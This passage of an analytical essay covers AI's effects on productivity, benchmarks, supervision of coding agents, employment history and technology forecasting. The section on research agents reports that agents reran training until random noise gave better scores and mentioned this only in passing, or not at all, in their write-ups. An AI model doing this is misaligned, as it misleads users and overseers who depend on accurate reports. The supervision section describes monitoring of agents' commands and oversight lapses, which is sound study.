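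The researchers trusted these figures even less than the ranges suggest. More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

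Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, each of which takes two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the programmer withholds those four tasks, the experiment will show no saving. Random assignment cannot correct this, because it applies only to the tasks the programmer submits.

Measuring time had also become harder. Programmers now worked on something else while an agent did a task, so it was unclear how many hours to count for each task. The researchers concluded that AI probably helped more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that their data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

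METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoids the recruitment problem by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covers only one task, with an easily measured goal. It also doesn't measure how much AI helps compared with no AI, and that comparison may no longer be feasible for experienced programmers. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

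### A year of the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index doesn't rely on volunteers working without AI. It consists of 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as software, design, architecture and video animation. Evaluators compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). The figures up to mid-2026 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

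| Agent | Date of result | Score | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First half of 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Part of the rise comes from better software around the models, which gives them tools and lets them work for longer. Customers pay for the result, so the source of the rise makes little difference to them.

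Suppose a research team had measured the best agent in October 2025 and taken a year to analyse the data, get through peer review and publish, which is fairly quick for an academic journal. A company that commissions 1,000 such projects a year would read in the autumn of 2026 that AI could do about 25 of them acceptably. By early November, the correct number was 413. The study would have been accurate for October 2025, but anyone who took it as a description of the present would have underestimated the number by a factor of more than 16.

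A series of dated results stays useful longer than a single figure. Between October and mid-2026, the odds of success (projects done acceptably divided by projects failed) rose from 0.026 to 0.188, about sevenfold in a little under eight months. If the odds had kept rising at that rate, the share of projects done acceptably would have reached about 38% by early November, close to the actual 41.3%. But the projection depends on the choice of curve, as it does with every benchmark. If the percentage had kept growing at its earlier rate instead, it would have been about 48% in November and would pass 100% early in 2027, which is impossible.

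A score of 41.3% also means that the agent did worse than a professional on 141 projects, and someone has to find out which ones. At 2.5%, hardly anyone would have delegated the work, so there was little to check.

Other tests of office work also show AI progressing quickly but leaving work unfinished. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI on tasks from their own workplace, the research group Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. In an earlier attempt by a colleague, AI had failed every task. By October the best models scored 65% on average. But in a test the following month, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models, including Fable 5.2, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

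### Agents that oversold their research

Epoch AI also tested whether models could match AI researchers' best work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) chose a training method that researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the paper describing that method, 3,000 hours each of computing on graphics chips and asked for a new method that would beat a strong existing one. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and allowing for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

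Both agents nevertheless reported progress, having repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. If a method has no effect and scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model that had evidently memorised details of the human paper, scored highest but did not match the paper's result.

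This was a hard test because a published method is a success picked out from many failed attempts. Most human researchers with the same computing budget would probably not have matched it either, though they might have admitted that they had fallen short.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set an easier standard. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each, and asked researchers who had written the original papers to review the results. The reviewers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. One reviewer wrote that "the experiments and methodological choices were bizarre, and hard to understand."

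The agents did all of the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, but they showed poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after quick tests on small datasets, then finished with more than half of their budget for using the model unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Another run with a different model and different software around it failed in similar ways.

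The human reviewers may have been harsh, because they had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. Two papers is also a very small sample. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account by the same team, acknowledges that the team's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. It also describes how they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them.

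Both studies support one of the patterns seen in earlier automation, that machines do worse outside the conditions they were built for. Developers can train a model on tasks that have a score or a test, but open research questions have neither. METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic is consistent with both studies, since people there still choose the questions and check the results. The studies do not show a lasting limit, because they tested models from before the autumn of 2026, and Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 in November includes solutions to two open problems in black hole physics.

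The overstated results matter because they can hide failures from users. When an agent stops with an error message, its user knows to step in, but a busy user may believe a polished report of a success that did not happen. Few companies will check routine work as thoroughly as Epoch's researchers, who had to check every claim, or Kirgis and his colleagues, who spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs.

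### How people supervise coding agents

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. A perfect supervisor would also have approved 97% if 97% of the commands were safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

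A controlled test provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Once in each session, the software replaced an ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

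The decline fits the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited, and Mitchell and her co-authors had expected it for coding agents. But tiredness explains only the fall from 17% to 5%. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early in a session, before they had much time to get bored. They may have trusted the tool, or treated the requests as an obstacle to their work, as many people treat terms of service. They were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, so programmers might be more careful with their own code.

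Anthropic compared the testers with *auto mode*, in which a second AI system reviews each command and blocks those it judges dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a human reviewer to auto mode would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had caught these 116 commands at the same rate as the rest, they would have caught about 17. The testers therefore tended to miss the same commands as auto mode, whereas the radiologists and AI in Stockholm missed different cancers.

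Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these data to justify a change that makes people more productive with it. The gap is so large that it is hard to attribute to the choice of test, though it would help if an outside team repeated the comparison. Anthropic's data from real sessions are weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

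Users pay more attention to larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual commands. A plan concerns what the programmer wants, which the programmer knows better than the agent does. Judging a command may require knowing what is on a server the programmer has not looked at for months.

People also interrupt Claude Code without being asked, new users in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, according to an Anthropic study reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users also let more sessions run without approving each step. Anthropic interprets both differences as a change of strategy, from checking everything to watching and intervening when necessary. The Decoder puts more weight on how small the increase in interruptions is. Neither interpretation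 shows whether people interrupt at the right moments, which would require counting the harmful actions they stopped and the ones they let through. Bainbridge would doubt the new strategy because it relies on people noticing a rare problem in work they are not doing themselves.

Anthropic drew much the same conclusion as Google's engineers did when they caught colleagues asleep at the wheel. On 14 August it began making auto mode the default for most of its individual and team customers. But if auto mode blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user then gets the cases the machine could not resolve, much like the operators in Bainbridge's control rooms. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

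Human review has become the bottleneck in software production at many companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but output and employment did not rise to match. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in requests for revision. These reviewers were evidently still reading the code, unlike most of the testers who approved dangerous commands. If managers press them to keep up with the agents, they may start to approve more code without reading it as closely.

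### Which results go out of date

The 19% slowdown in METR's 2025 trial depended on how often Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were right, and it was probably out of date within a year. The programmers wrongly believed that AI had saved them time, and this kind of misjudgement is more likely to last, because a better model does not help people judge how long a task would have taken without it. Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, which people may easily mistake for speed. METR still treats programmers' own estimates of their gains as unreliable. This is a good reason to be sceptical of surveys in which workers say how much time AI saves them, even if the savings are now real.

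Like the slowdown, the Remote Labor Index scores and the research agents' failures are results that a new model can overturn in months. The testers' falling attention is closer to the findings of the vigilance experiments, which have held up through several generations of machines. Training or a better display might improve attention, but a more capable agent would probably make it worse, since users would see fewer errors and expect even fewer.

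Even so, worse supervision need not mean worse results. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous, and its user catches 17% of the dangerous ones. Then 83 get through. If a better agent proposes only ten dangerous commands and its bored user catches 5% of them, nine or ten get through, about a ninth as many. The first user's checks also made little difference, since without them the number getting through would have risen only from 83 to 100.

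## Employment: bank tellers, telephone operators and jobs exposed to AI

If agents write most of a company's code, one might expect the company to employ fewer programmers. Economists who doubt this often cite bank tellers, who kept their jobs for decades after the cash machine arrived. This account is accurate but incomplete, because it usually ends around 2010.

### Bank tellers

The number of American bank tellers rose slightly as cash machines spread, from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, made this example famous. American banks had about 400,000 cash machines by 2010. The average city branch employed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number in cities rose 43% over the same period. Tellers handled less cash and spent more of their time selling loans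 and credit cards.

With 35% fewer tellers per branch and 43% more branches, banks would have employed about 7% fewer tellers in cities. They would have needed 54% more branches to keep the number of tellers the same, so the national increase must have come partly from other places or years. Banks expanded partly because branches became cheaper, but also because in the same decades states and Congress lifted restrictions on where banks could open them. The MIT economist David Autor mentions these changes in the law in his account of bank tellers.

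After 2010, customers began to bank on their phones, and banks closed branches. By 2023 there were about 350,000 tellers, down more than a third from 2010. Mergers and the financial crisis contributed, but phones gave customers much less reason to visit a branch, whereas cash machines had taken over part of what tellers did there. In a talk to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still used tellers as an example of automation that increased employment, and left out the later decline.

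Bessen's general explanation is about demand. Suppose that a machine cuts the labour needed for each unit of a product to a fraction *a* of what it was, and that the price falls in proportion. If demand has elasticity *ε*, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises sales by about *ε*%, sales are multiplied by *a*^(−*ε*) and employment by

*a* × *a*^(−*ε*) = *a*^(1 − *ε*).

If the machine halves the labour needed per unit, a demand elasticity of 1.5 raises employment by 41%, while an elasticity of 0.5 lowers it by 29%. Elasticity also changes over time. In the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew, because people who owned few clothes bought many more when cloth became cheap. Once they had enough, further automation cut jobs. Employment growth early in a technology's use is therefore weak evidence about later years.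 If *a*, the labour needed per unit, falls to zero, higher demand creates no work.

### Telephone operators

For telephone operators, *a* came close to zero in a single night when their city switched to automatic exchanges. In 1920 most callers still asked an operator to connect them by plugging a cord into a switchboard, and this was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next two decades AT&T switched more than half its network to dial telephones and automatic exchanges, one city at a time. Operators still handled long-distance calls and enquiries, but few local calls.

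The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross used the dates of these conversions to compare cities that had switched with cities that had not. They studied two groups of women in census records and found different results for each.

The first group was young women who reached working age after the conversion. Far fewer of them became operators, but they were as likely to have a job as young women elsewhere. More of them became typists and secretaries, or worked in restaurants. The second group was women who were already operators when their city converted. Ten years later they were less likely to be working than women who had been operators in other cities, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

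The local economy replaced the lost jobs, but the new ones went mostly to other people. Anyone who cites only the replacement of jobs will conclude that automation did little harm and overlook the workers who lost theirs.

It is uncertain whether AI would leave newcomers as well off. Telephone operators held only about 2% of young women's jobs, and offices were hiring many typists at the time. Amodei argues that because AI is general, it may reach neighbouring occupations at the same time. His argument applies here because clerical work is among the most exposed to language models.

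The case also supports the claim that adoption is slow. Almon Strowger patented an automatic exchange in 1891, AT&T began converting its network in 1919, and the last American operators who connected local calls by hand worked until around 1980. But the slow national pace did not protect operators whose city switched early, for example in 1925.

### Horses

Wassily Leontief, who won a Nobel Prize in economics, thought workers might eventually lose their role in production entirely. In 1983 he compared them to farm horses, whose role shrank and then disappeared when tractors arrived.

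The history of horses shows that demand can rise for decades and then collapse. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, while railways spread across the country, partly because horses were needed to cart goods to and from the stations. A forecaster in 1900 could have pointed to 60 years in which new machines had made horses more useful. The population peaked at about 26 million around 1915. By 1960 only about three million were left, because engines could now pull ploughs, carts and carriages, which was nearly all the work people had kept horses for.

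Unlike horses, which offered mainly muscle, displaced workers can learn other jobs. People can also vote, buy things, own shares in the companies that make the machines replacing them, and do work that depends on conversation. These are good reasons to expect that people will always find something useful to do, but weaker reasons to expect that it will pay well. A farmer in 1950 could still have found work for a spare horse, but feeding the horse cost more than the work was worth.

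Leontief's comparison of workers to horses refutes the idea that demand for whatever a machine replaces must eventually return. Because it is a single case, it cannot show that AI will do to workers what engines did to horses.

### A direct test for a break

Single occupations can support either view, so it helps to look at all of them together. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of job were between 1999 and 2019. The reports came from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and conditions of each job. Scholl and Hanson reasoned that if a revolution had begun, either the amount of automation or the kinds of job being automated should have changed.

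Scholl and Hanson first tried to predict how automated a job was from its pay, the number of people doing it, and two published measures of vulnerability to automation. These explained about 15% of the variation in automation between jobs, while the 25 most useful job features in O*NET explained about 55%. The best single predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, and another was how much of the work consists of repeating the same tasks. Neither would have been surprising in 1960. The same features predicted automation at the beginning and end of the period, and Scholl and Hanson saw no change in the average level of automation. Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, lose pay or workers.

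The finding about features is more reliable than the finding about levels. In *Automation*, a blog post on the results, Hanson (2019) warned that the experts' standards might have drifted. An office that seemed highly automated in 1999 might have seemed ordinary in 2019, which would hide a large increase. But if standards drifted in the same way for all jobs, the ranking of jobs would stay the same. The data also include fewer than two reports per type of job for the whole 20 years, so estimates of how any one job changed are rough.

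Scholl and Hanson concluded that workers have "little to fear" even if an automation revolution comes. Their data cannot support this, because they measured what happened to jobs after modest changes in automation, and large changes may have different effects, as they did for horses.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reached a similar result in 2022 with a different method. It collected the occupations that writers on automation had named as most at risk and compared their growth from 1999 to 2009 with their growth from 2008 to 2018. It found little sign that job losses had accelerated. It also found that some writers had overcounted the jobs at risk. They had counted three million drivers as vulnerable to self-driving trucks, but only 1.7 million drove heavy trucks, and some of those drove cement mixers locally.

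Neither study can show how language models affect employment, because both datasets end before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In a May 2025 note added to his post *No Recent Automation Revolution* (2020), Hanson reported that five more years of data had changed little. Even these data include at most the first couple of years of chatbots, when few companies had reorganised work around them.

An index from 2025 suggests that language models affect different jobs. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had three AI models score about 19,000 tasks from O*NET on four properties:

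- how much people differ in their ability to do the task
- how much digital data about it exists
- how much it depends on knowledge that is hard to put into words
- whether the human brain has a natural advantage at it

Management, science and engineering had the highest exposure scores, and construction, farming and maintenance had the lowest. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. The scores correlated negatively with three indices from before language models, so jobs that researchers considered risky in 2017 tended to be rated safer in 2025.

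This is consistent with Scholl and Hanson, who measured how automated jobs had become, whereas Schaal estimated how automatable they are in principle. Schaal's estimates come from AI models, and some are odd. Pharmacy technicians, for example, rank among the five most exposed occupations, which Schaal suspects is an error. But an earlier index that agrees fairly closely with Schaal's (a correlation of 0.72) also matches what people use Microsoft's Copilot for. So the kinds of work that machines can do have probably changed, which is one of the two signs of a revolution that Scholl and Hanson looked for. This does not show whether jobs will disappear as a result.

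### The 47% estimate

The most famous forecast in this field came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, who first circulated it in 2013. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702 occupations, using O*NET features such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They classed occupations with a probability of automation above 70% as high-risk, and these held 47% of American jobs. Frey and Osborne suggested that automation might be possible within "a decade or two", but did not predict how many jobs would disappear.

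Other researchers thought the method overstated the risk, because people in the same occupation do different tasks. A 2016 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked at the tasks that individual workers reported and estimated that 9% of jobs were highly automatable.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, checked the forecast against what happened between 2019 and 2024.

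| Risk according to Frey and Osborne | Occupations checked | Average change in employment | Average change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | +21% |
| Low | 16 | +8% | +22% |

The low-risk occupations did best, as the forecast implied, but a small occupation can shift the averages a lot because every occupation has the same weight. Fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131%, are in the high-risk group. Without them, its average would be about −6%, the same as for the moderate group. The groups look less different when we count the occupations in which employment fell, which were 58% of the high-risk group, 61% of the moderate group and 50% of the low-risk group.

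The sample also omits occupations in the middle of the range, because its 70 occupations come from two lists of the jobs to which Copilot is most and least applicable. The pandemic disrupted employment during the period as well. The study therefore offers weak support for Frey and Osborne's ranking, and the end of their second decade is still years away. It does not support the common reading of "47% at high risk" as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would soon be gone.

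Some of the steepest falls were in jobs that Frey and Osborne thought almost certain to be automatable. The number of telemarketers fell by 51%, switchboard operators by 47% and other telephone operators by 17%. Older technology may explain much of this, and telemarketing had been struggling since 2003, when Americans gained the right to block sales calls.

The forecast was least accurate about what machines would learn to do. Frey and Osborne gave writers, editors and mathematicians a risk of about 4% to 6% because they believed creative work would be hard to automate. All three are now on the list of jobs to which Copilot is most applicable. Yet employment in the listed occupations grew by 4% between 2019 and 2024, while it fell by about 1% in the occupations where Copilot is least applicable. Exposure to AI had not reduced overall employment in the listed occupations by 2024, but that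 was before agents could do much of their work.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use this kind of history to make the fullest recent case that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. That still allows for a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution, but they expect it to take decades.

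Their main reason is that three processes run at different speeds. *Invention* produces new methods, such as language models. *Innovation* turns these methods into products, such as coding agents. *Adoption* spreads the products through homes and companies, which have to reorganise to benefit from them. A laboratory can speed up invention without speeding up innovation or adoption much.

Electricity is their standard example. Factory owners at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, arranged the factory around the flow of work, and changed training and management. This took about 40 years. Narayanan claimed in July 2026 that companies had hardly begun the equivalent change for AI, even in software.

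Measures of AI adoption differ greatly depending on whether they count users or working hours. ChatGPT had reached about 10% of the world's population by July 2025, less than three years after its launch, according to a study that Broady and colleagues cite. Factories adopted electric motors more slowly. But Narayanan, in slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, points out that although 40% of American adults were using generative AI in 2024, it figured in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Programmers, at least, now use AI far more. The historian Lee Vinsel argued as recently as November that people were still adopting it in "the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

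The essay's second main claim is that people will stay in control and spend more and more of their work controlling AI. In his July talk, Narayanan compared future office workers to crane operators, who direct a machine that does the lifting. He also gave a technical reason to expect this. His team measured agents' reliability as well as their accuracy, for example whether an agent that succeeds 70% of the time always succeeds at the same tasks or fails at random. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He argued that, for now, an agent can have any two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, work without supervision or handle high-stakes tasks.

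The claim about control is useful because someone could refute it soon. Most of the framework is harder to test, since a process that takes decades will look slow for years under almost any theory. The claim is also partly advice. Narayanan said that a world in which AI runs companies would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy, and that preventing it would take hard work and politics. If companies hand over control anyway, he could say that they ignored his advice, but his prediction would still have failed. Users who approve 97% of an agent's requests are only formally in control.

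### The critics' replies

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay posted online, accepts that change will be slow at first but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are not justified in inferring from gradual effects that AI will be continuous with past technologies. The history of horses supports this criticism. Engines took about 45 years to replace them, an ordinary pace for a new technology, and the horses' jobs still never came back. The record of electricity mainly shows how fast a technology spreads, which is a separate question from how much work it finally leaves.

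Another reply, *AI is not a normal technology* by the blogger theahura (2026), argues that the dispute depends on whether AI will learn to do everything people can do, and do it better, because only then would no jobs be left. The essay proposes working towards this by paying people to record themselves doing a task, then training the next model on the recordings. This answers part of the argument about knowledge that workers cannot put into words, because a recording can capture what they do without their having to explain it.

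Employment depends on more than whether AI can match people at their jobs. Law and payment rules can protect a job that software does well, as the case of radiologists shows. Jobs can also disappear while AI still falls short of people in many ways. If AI agents did 80% of the work in an occupation and demand for its product hardly grew, most of the workers would have to leave, even though no machine could do the whole job.

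Narayanan has since moved some way towards his critics' view. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (2026), he said that AI would do any task that someone can specify precisely enough. People would keep the work between tasks, such as deciding what to do next, because no one can foresee everything that might go wrong. This is a much smaller role than bank tellers kept after the cash machine. It also depends on how companies judge risk, which may change as AI improves.

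He still rejects the idea that a laboratory breakthrough could suddenly put everyone out of work. He argued in July that even an AI that designed its own successor would have to wait for clinical trials, regulators and customers, though he did allow that such a breakthrough could make future effects unlike past ones. In the same talk he said AI was nowhere close to the surprising insights of great scientists. AI's results in mathematics since then have weakened that judgement, but he had already said that AI improves fastest where it can check its answers, as it can in mathematics. In October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), he was still defending his main thesis that past technologies offer a road map for this one.

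### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Announcements of layoffs are the most visible evidence of job losses and among the least reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, examined several that made headlines:

- Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February and credited AI. Its workforce had more than tripled during the pandemic, and it was under heavy financial pressure.
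- Snap, which runs a messaging app, cut about 1,000 in April and also cited AI. An activist investor had been demanding savings, and many of the cuts were in its augmented-reality division instead of in programming generally.
- Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, cut 3,000 in May. Journalists linked this to its deals with AI companies, but its chief executive said that AI had nothing to do with it.

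In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than a lack of money. In another, of over 1,000 executives, 21% said they had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they were already using.

The second survey is less reassuring than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Someone who loses a job because an executive expects AI to do it has still lost the job. The company may have to rehire if the AI fails, but if it works, the cut was just early. Spending on AI can also lead to job losses. Broady and colleagues cite a report by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which observed that money for technology jobs may be going to AI even where AI isn't doing the work.

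The same report counted 83,387 announced job cuts in April 2026, up from 60,620 in March, but the total for the first four months of the year was half that of a year earlier. In recent years American employers have typically laid off or dismissed over 1.5 million people a month, so announced cuts are a small part of normal turnover. The count also leaves out companies that shrink by not replacing people who leave.

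### Young workers and call centres

If companies respond to AI mainly by hiring less, beginners will be affected first. Schaal describes two studies from 2025 that found this. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University and his colleagues found that employment of workers in their early twenties had fallen by 13% in the most exposed occupations, relative to less exposed ones. The fall was larger where people used AI to replace work rather than to assist with it. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum of Harvard University found that companies that had adopted AI cut their hiring of beginners by 22% from 2023. Both teams suspect that experienced workers are safer because they know things that nobody has written down.

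This is the opposite of what happened to telephone operators, where women already in the job suffered and newcomers found other work. The difference makes sense because AT&T removed the operators' jobs in one night, whereas a company with a useful but unreliable tool keeps the staff who can check it and stops recruiting. Companies may also suffer later, since one that trains no beginners will eventually run short of experts.

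Other researchers found no clear effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had made no measurable difference to either up to 2024, and they could rule out average effects of more than about 2%. Yale University's Budget Lab reported in 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread. Anthropic's own economist still saw no significant effect in July 2026.

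These results can be reconciled. Suppose workers in their early twenties hold 10% of the jobs in an occupation, and their employment falls by 13%. The occupation loses 1.3% of its jobs, which a year of normal growth could offset. The change would barely show up in a study of average pay and hours.

The cause is harder to establish. American interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, so they would probably have recruited fewer beginners in 2023 even without AI. Brynjolfsson's team compared workers within the same companies to allow for this, which helps, but a company short of money may cut junior programmers before junior accountants for reasons unrelated to AI. The finding would be more convincing if the gap kept widening after those pressures eased.

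Call-centre employment is already falling. Broady and colleagues report that the United States had 7% fewer customer service representatives in 2024 than in 2019. The number of interpreters and translators fell by 9%, although Narayanan used translators in July as an example of stable employment. We don't know how much AI contributed to either decline. Companies had been moving calls abroad and customers onto websites for years, and the clothing chain H&M did not mention AI when it announced in February 2026 that it was cutting 181 call-centre jobs in Chicago. If AI can do call-centre work, Hinton is probably right that rising demand won't save the jobs.

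### Why flat totals fit both views

In the first years of a technology, total employment gives little evidence about which view is right. The highest estimate of AI's share of working hours in 2024 is 3.5%. If AI saved people a quarter of that time, the saving would be about 0.9% of all working hours, roughly as much as American employment grows in an ordinary year.

Suppose the saving doubles every year, as a defender of the break view might expect. It would be 1.8% in the second year, 3.5% in the third and 14% in the fifth. If it instead grew by 0.9 points each year, it would be 1.8%, 2.6% and 4.4% in those years. The two paths are identical for two years and differ by less than a point in the third. Ordinary ups and downs in the economy would hide that difference, and rising demand could hide a larger one.

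Between the censuses of 1920 and 1930, AT&T was replacing telephone operators in one city after another, but the number of operators in the United States rose from about 190,000 to about 250,000 because people were making so many more calls. The national total did not reveal the effects of automation, which were already visible in the cities where AT&T had replaced operators. Similarly, the effects of AI should appear first in the hiring of beginners and in the companies that have reorganised around it.

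## Forecasts of technological progress and how they scored

Employment totals may take years to show whether AI is following the path of earlier technologies. Companies, students and governments have to plan before then, so they rely on forecasts. How much they should trust these forecasts depends on how predictable technology has been and whether forecasters tend to expect too much or too little.

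### How far ahead a cost trend is useful

The simplest way to forecast is to assume that a trend will continue. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this method on the costs of many products. They started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many other technologies get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year, though the percentage is usually much smaller.

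In their model, the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, changes each year by a fixed trend *μ* plus a random shock *n*:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ.

The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of *σ*. They are permanent, so a bad year raises the starting point for every later year.

A forecaster doesn't know *μ* and estimates it from the average of the last *m* yearly changes. A forecast for *τ* years ahead can then go wrong in two ways. New shocks will occur, one per year, and these add *σ*²*τ* to the variance of the error. The estimated trend is also slightly wrong, with a variance of *σ*²/*m*, and projecting it over *τ* years multiplies that variance by *τ*². The total is

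*σ*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

For solar panels, *σ* is about 0.15. With a trend estimated from five years and a forecast five years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (5 + 5) = 0.225, and the standard deviation is 0.47. Because this is on a logarithmic scale, the typical error is a factor of e^0.47, or about 1.6. If the forecast is $100, an actual cost of $62 or $161 would be no great surprise. The same calculation gives these typical errors for other horizons:

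| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 years | Trend estimated from 33 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 2.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 20 | 4.5 times | 2.3 times |

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond pretended to be at various dates in the past and made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted, because good years tend to follow good years. They added a term for this to the model, which in the example above would raise the typical error from a factor of 1.6 to almost 2. The forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of the data series were long enough to tell.

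The test makes forecasting look somewhat easier than it was. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They chose which to drop using the complete cost series, which nobody could have seen at the time. A forecaster in the 1960s might well have expected nuclear power to get cheaper, as the experts did. For several decades, expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

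Fast-improving technologies are also harder to predict. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half in a typical year, but *σ* was 0.83, so the same five-year forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of about 14. Adding production data doesn't necessarily help. *Wright's law* relates cost to the total number of units produced so far instead of to time, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when Moore's law gives a large error, Wright's law usually gives a similar one in the same direction.

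The larger limitation is that the formula needs a series of past costs, so it cannot predict the date of the first driverless taxi or the first machine proof of a famous theorem. For first-time events like these, people have mostly relied on expert judgement.

### Scoring old predictions

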